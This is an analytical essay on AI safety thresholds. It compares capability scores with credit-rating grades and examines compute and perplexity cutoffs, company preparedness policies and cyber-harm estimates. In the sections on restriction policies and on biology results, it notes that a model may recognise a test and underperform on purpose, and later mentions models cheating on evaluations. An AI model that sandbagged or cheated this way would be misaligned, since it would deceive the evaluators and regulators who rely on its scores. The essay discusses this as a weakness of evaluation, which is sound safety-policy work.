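Banks have far better data, because a large bank has many borrowers and each one either defaults within a year or doesn't. The Basel II rules required banks to regularly compare the actual default rate in each rating grade with the rate they had predicted. Grouping scores into grades made this comparison possible, because few borrowers share exactly the same score. The rules required at least seven grades for borrowers who had not defaulted.

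Even so, Tasche writes that the monotonicity condition is hard to verify in practice. He allows a bank to justify it by economic reasoning instead, if that reasoning makes clear that a cutoff is the right kind of rule for detecting likely defaulters. But if a graph shows the likelihood ratio changing direction, Tasche takes this as a reason to question whether the score is reliable.

Banks can also combine several years of data, but only if they assume that something stays the same from year to year. In one approach Tasche describes, the probability of default at each score is constant, and a downturn only moves borrowers to worse scores. In another, the overall default rate changes, but the distribution of scores among defaulters and among non-defaulters doesn't, so the likelihood ratios stay the same. Either assumption would let an AI regulator use results from older models. But a score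 that indicated danger two years ago might not today if defenders have better tools, or it might indicate more danger if attackers have learned to use models better.

### What a threat model would have to show

A *threat model* describes who might cause harm, what they would have to do, and how an AI system could help. For AI, it could serve the same purpose as economic reasoning does for credit scores. It would have to show that capability doesn't fall as the score rises and that danger doesn't fall as capability rises, but not that every increase in the score brings more danger.

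One check is whether the test measures something that actually holds attackers back. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is weak protection. If they are right, accurate advice may matter a great deal, and a test of advice could be a good guide to danger. Jia and colleagues are scientists with about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, but their organisation, SecureBio, also developed the Virology Capabilities Test, so independent support for their argument would be valuable.

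The strongest general argument for a rising relation between score and danger is that an attacker could use a more capable model in every way they could use a weaker one, so it should be at least as dangerous under the same safeguards. This works only if the higher-scoring model has all the abilities of the lower-scoring one. Suppose one model solves four routine tasks in a test and another solves only the hardest, which is the step that attackers can't do themselves. The first model scores higher, but the second is more useful to attackers. Evaluators can look for this pattern without any danger labels by checking whether higher-scoring models solve the tasks that lower-scoring ones do.

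The argument also has to account for whatever else changes with the score, such as safeguards, access controls and the help that models give defenders. A regulator could account for safeguards and access controls by comparing models under the same release conditions, but accounting for the help to defenders requires evidence about how attackers and defenders use the models.

Finally, anyone making the argument should state in advance what evidence would count against it. One example would be if novices using the higher-scoring of two models, under the same safeguards, completed fewer steps in a trial than those using the other. A small difference could easily be due to chance, as in the samples above. A large one that appeared again in a second trial would give the regulator the same reason to doubt the test that a bank has to doubt its credit score when it sees a dip.

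## Do the thresholds now used for AI meet the condition?

Whether a threshold must meet the monotonicity condition depends on how a regulator uses it. A regulator can clear the models below the threshold, select the models above it for closer review, or restrict those models automatically.

### Clearing, reviewing and restricting

A cutoff that clears models works if every score below it has a likelihood ratio under the critical ratio *k*. The order of the higher scores doesn't matter, because those models go on to further evaluation. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most advanced, describes how to choose tests for this purpose. Evaluators look for tasks that seem to be prerequisites for a dangerous ability, then try as hard as an attacker would to get the model to do them. If a task is a prerequisite, a model that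 can't do it lacks the dangerous ability, so failure is strong evidence that the model doesn't pose that threat. Success may be only weak evidence of danger, because many harmless models may succeed too.

A cutoff that only triggers a review can be much lower, because reviewing a safe model is a less serious mistake than restricting it. In this reference's first constructed table, if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule without a review restricts models that score 6 and releases models that score 8, because danger dips at 8.

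Suppose that a review causes a tenth of the loss from restricting a safe model and always reveals whether the model is dangerous. Reviewing a group is then better than either releasing or restricting it when between 2.5 and 90 percent of its models are dangerous. Every group that scores two or more falls in this range, so the dip no longer affects the decision. Reviewing the 43 models in these groups causes a loss of 4.3 units, compared with 17 for the best cutoff rule without a review.

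An automatic restriction has no later step to correct its mistakes. It requires the likelihood ratio to cross *k* exactly once, at the cutoff. METR separates this use of a score from clearing a model. Under its template, developers publish "early warning" scores, below which they are confident that a model lacks a hazardous capability. They also publish their best estimate of how a model with the capability would score. Developers need more evidence about models that score between the two.

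In practice, one cutoff often has two uses. If a rule calls for review of models above a cutoff and nobody examines the rest, the rule also clears every model below the cutoff.

### Training compute as a first filter

The EU's AI Act has a cutoff of this kind. It classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk and places stricter requirements on their providers (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). Under the text adopted in 2024, the classification is only a presumption. A provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can give models below the cutoff the same classification.

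The Act's Code of Practice asks signatories that provide such models to estimate and model the systemic risks. Crossing the cutoff therefore leads mainly to assessment and other duties, not to a ban. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them.

Models trained with more compute aren't always more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. A cutoff between the two would restrict the weaker model and release the stronger one. This doesn't matter for the EU rule if both models used more than 10²⁵ operations, because the rule's cutoff would then treat them alike. A single pair also can't show that the likelihood ratio falls across a population of models.

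The rule is weaker when it clears models below the cutoff. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of its previous level each year (an invented rate). An ability that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take less than 10²⁵ in two years, so a model that had it could fall below the cutoff. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if someone notices them.

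Koessler and colleagues call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter because developers can measure it easily and estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. They recommend using compute to identify models that deserve scrutiny, and capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity* as a different common measure. It measures how well a model predicts the next token of text or code it has not seen, with lower figures meaning better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test data as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, an OpenAI model began solving open problems in mathematics.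 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's own figures give GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 similar perplexity, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later. Perplexity largely missed the progress between them, which came almost entirely from further training after the prediction stage and from the shift to models that reason before answering. A limit strict enough to stop GPT-5.2 would probably have stopped GPT-4 as well. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, which implies that it also scored better than GPT-5.2. Perplexity therefore seems to rank some models in the wrong order, as compute does.

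Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and that developers use different data. But perplexity reflects some progress that compute doesn't. thezvi quotes a METR employee who, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better than compute alone because a large part of recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

Choosing the limit would also be difficult. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki admitted nobody could easily have predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. This may be a reason to pause and investigate before reaching that range, but it doesn't show that every model beyond a particular perplexity is dangerous.

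A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* described perplexity as a basis for shared thresholds "alongside other evaluations". To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor its models. That requirement is closer to a review than to an automatic restriction. But *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

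### Thresholds in company policies

Developers usually write their own thresholds in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities that create new risks of severe harm, at two levels, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' cyber thresholds, which the table paraphrases.

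| Policy | What a model must do to cross the cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
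| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow. Applying either company's thresholds requires judging how test scores relate to capability, but Google DeepMind's also requires judging how capability relates to harm, so a model could reach OpenAI's High level without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Anthropic listed cyber attacks as a possible serious risk without deciding on a threshold, and later dropped the category.

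OpenAI's wording may soon change. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but in August, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that the company was rewriting it.

None of these thresholds contains a score, so the monotonicity condition applies only once someone chooses a test and a cutoff. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework includes almost nothing about the evaluations. People who have seen the results make the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews at each stage between training and release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the resulting decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

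OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites both evaluations and expert assessments for the company's conclusion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, even though it had not yet classified the model as Critical.

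A policy of restricting a model until someone can rule out a dangerous ability amounts to clearing models with low scores. This policy works even if the highest scores are not the strongest evidence of danger, but it fails if dangerous models can underperform and score like safe ones.

In biology, Anterola and colleagues describe results that suggest the condition may not hold. Three successive versions of Claude Opus scored about 35, 38 and 42 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test. In Anthropic's trials with experts, access to the first version multiplied people's scores for laboratory protocols by 1.82, and access to the second by 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. But Anthropic judged the third version slightly less helpful than the second, despite its higher benchmark score, and found that it made more critical errors.

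The fall may not be real, because the trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, and the third version may have recognised the test and underperformed. Anthropic's newer policy doesn't specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model has crossed the policy's biological thresholds. The company must instead make a compelling argument that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophe.

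For AI that automates AI research, the thresholds concern the speed of progress. Anthropic's threshold is twice the usual rate for a year, and OpenAI's is five times the usual rate for several months. Anterola and colleagues show that the two add the same amount of extra progress if "several months" means three. Doubling the rate for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1, or one extra year's worth of progress. Five times the usual rate for a quarter of a year adds (5 − 1) × ¼, which is also one. Anterola and colleagues propose the five-fold version as a common minimum, but a model that doubled the rate for a year would add as much progress without crossing that threshold.

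### Two models and one simulated attack

Results on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack, show how far company policies can diverge. By the counts Anterola and colleagues use, GPT-5.5 completed it twice in ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview six times. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards, set up an access programme for trusted users and published its test results. Mythos Preview scored higher but triggered nothing under Anthropic's scaling policy, because the policy had no cyber threshold. This comparison covers only what the written policies required, not every precaution each company took.

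Anterola and colleagues propose a series of common minimum thresholds for abilities ranging from assisting with multi-step attacks to breaking into hardened targets alone. Both models would have crossed the lowest threshold, the tripwire described earlier, which requires only one full completion of the attack. The researchers prefer this to a success rate of, say, 5 percent because no model had completed the attack before 2026, and because a developer would find it harder to dispute a line between no completions and one.

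The proposed rule is better at flagging models than at clearing them. A model with a true success rate of 20 percent has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and one with a rate of 5 percent has a 40 percent chance. But a model that fails all ten could still have a true rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Anterola and colleagues list the rate for such models as below 5 percent, which ten attempts can't establish.

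To connect capability to harm, they use a formula for the expected annual harm from each type of attack:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the average harm from a success. For ransomware attacks on large businesses, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, 10 percent more with it, and $4 million of harm per success. If the extra 5,000 attempts succeed 60 percent of the time, as Mythos Preview did in the simulation, they cause $12 billion of harm. At GPT-5.5's 20 percent, the figure is $4 billion.

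A similar calculation for large-scale data theft brings the harm that depends on the score to $30 billion × *P*. Other types of attack, mainly phishing, fraud and common malware, add $49.9 billion whatever the score. With public access, the total is $49.9 billion for a model that never completes the simulation, $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5 and $67.9 billion for Mythos Preview.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure taken from a California law that applies it to single incidents. Every total, even the one for a model with no completions, is far above $1 billion, so the formula doesn't justify putting the cutoff between zero completions and one. They accept that their lowest threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures.

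The formula is more informative about how the cutoff depends on the way a developer releases the model. For each kind of release, a multiplier adjusts the harm relative to public access, and the cutoff is the score at which the adjusted harm reaches the limit. The table uses an invented limit of $9 billion a year and counts only the harm from ransomware and data theft that depends on the score.

| Release | Multiplier | Harm at 2 in 10 | Harm at 6 in 10 | Highest success rate within the limit |
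|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $12 billion | $36 billion | 15% |
| Public access | 1 | $6 billion | $18 billion | 30% |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.55 | $3.3 billion | $9.9 billion | 55% |
| Trusted users only | 0.009 | $0.05 billion | $0.16 billion | 100% |

GPT-5.5 would exceed this limit with open weights but not with public access. Mythos Preview would exceed it under every type of release except trusted access. A single cutoff for all releases would therefore be too lenient for open weights or too strict for trusted users. With the $1 billion limit and all types of attack included, the type of release alone determines whether a model exceeds the limit. A model with public access exceeds it at every score, while a model with trusted access stays below it even if it always succeeds.

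The researchers estimated these multipliers rather than measuring them. For trusted users, they assume that identity checks and monitoring exclude more than 99 percent of the exposure to skilled criminals, which only an audit could confirm. The success rates are just as uncertain. When Anterola and colleagues multiply estimates for each stage of an attack on a company network, they get a success rate of 8.4 percent, instead of the 60 percent taken from the simulation.

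The formula can't serve as evidence for the monotonicity condition either, because with the number of attempts and the harm per success held fixed, expected harm must rise with the success rate. The calculation also leaves out any help the model gives defenders, so harm minus benefit might not rise with the success rate. Anterola and colleagues tried offsetting three quarters of the harm from the most common attacks, which lowered the total for Mythos Preview to $30.7 billion.

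### Rules with several tests

Some policies use several cutoffs. Under METR's template, if a model reaches any of the listed benchmark cutoffs or has had special training on chemical or biological data, the developer must evaluate it more intensively and adopt safeguards that match the results. The example benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming, laboratory protocols and finding software flaws, and each developer sets its own cutoffs.

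Flagging a model that exceeds any one of several cutoffs reduces misses but adds false alarms. In a made-up example, each of five tests flags 60 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of safe ones, and the results are independent within each group. This rule then flags 99 percent of dangerous models and 23 percent of safe ones. Requiring a model to exceed all five cutoffs flags only 8 percent of dangerous models and almost no safe ones. If the tests all measured exactly the same thing, both rules would perform like a single test.

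A high false-alarm rate is acceptable if exceeding the cutoff leads to a closer look, but it would be harder to justify if exceeding the cutoff on one benchmark led directly to a ban.

Even with good tests, checking each score separately can flag a model that is less likely to be dangerous than one it clears. Suppose two independent tests both have the distributions of Example A, so that the joint likelihood ratio is exp(2(*s*₁ + *s*₂) − 4), and the rule flags a model if either score is above 1.64. The rule flags a model that scores 1.7 and −1, whose likelihood ratio is 0.07, but clears one that scores 1.6 on both tests, whose ratio is 11. It catches 87 percent of dangerous models and flags 9.75 percent of safe ones. A single cutoff on the sum of the scores would catch 94 percent of dangerous models at the same false-alarm rate.

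The sum is better in this case because both tests measure the same danger. If one test concerned biological weapons and the other cyber attacks, either ability alone could make a model dangerous. Separate cutoffs would then make more sense, because a low score on one test should not cancel a high score on the other. On METR's list, the biology and cyber benchmarks concern different threats, while the general benchmarks overlap.

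### Simple rules and wider judgement

A fixed cutoff is harder to argue away when a company is eager to release a model. Anterola and colleagues warn that if nobody can compare or audit thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one and still claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors', which pressures the others to do the same. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards. A common cutoff on a standard test would let outsiders check, at least in part, whether companies' standards are comparable.

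Wider judgement can consider what a score leaves out, such as safeguards, the planned form of release, or signs that a model cheated. In the constructed example above, review did much better than the best cutoff rule, but only because the reviewers made no mistakes. If they wrongly restricted a tenth of the 38 safe models they saw, review would still do better than the rule as long as they wrongly cleared fewer than about 44 percent of the dangerous ones. Reviewers under strong commercial pressure might make more mistakes than that.

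Koessler and colleagues propose a way to combine risk and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a *risk threshold*, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that it will accept. Other industries already set such limits. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Analysts then model how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. When a model is ready, the company relies mainly on the capability threshold because it is easier to test.

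Analysts can also use the modelling step to check that estimated risk crosses the limit only once as capability rises. If the estimate falls back below the limit at some higher level of capability, they would have to decide whether they trust it enough to release models at that level.

Koessler and colleagues don't think the estimates are reliable enough to be the sole basis for such decisions. They warn that a strict risk threshold would give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Two years later, Jackson and colleagues still found no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. In nuclear power and aerospace, engineers can usually specify in advance how a system might fail, but that is much harder for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings.
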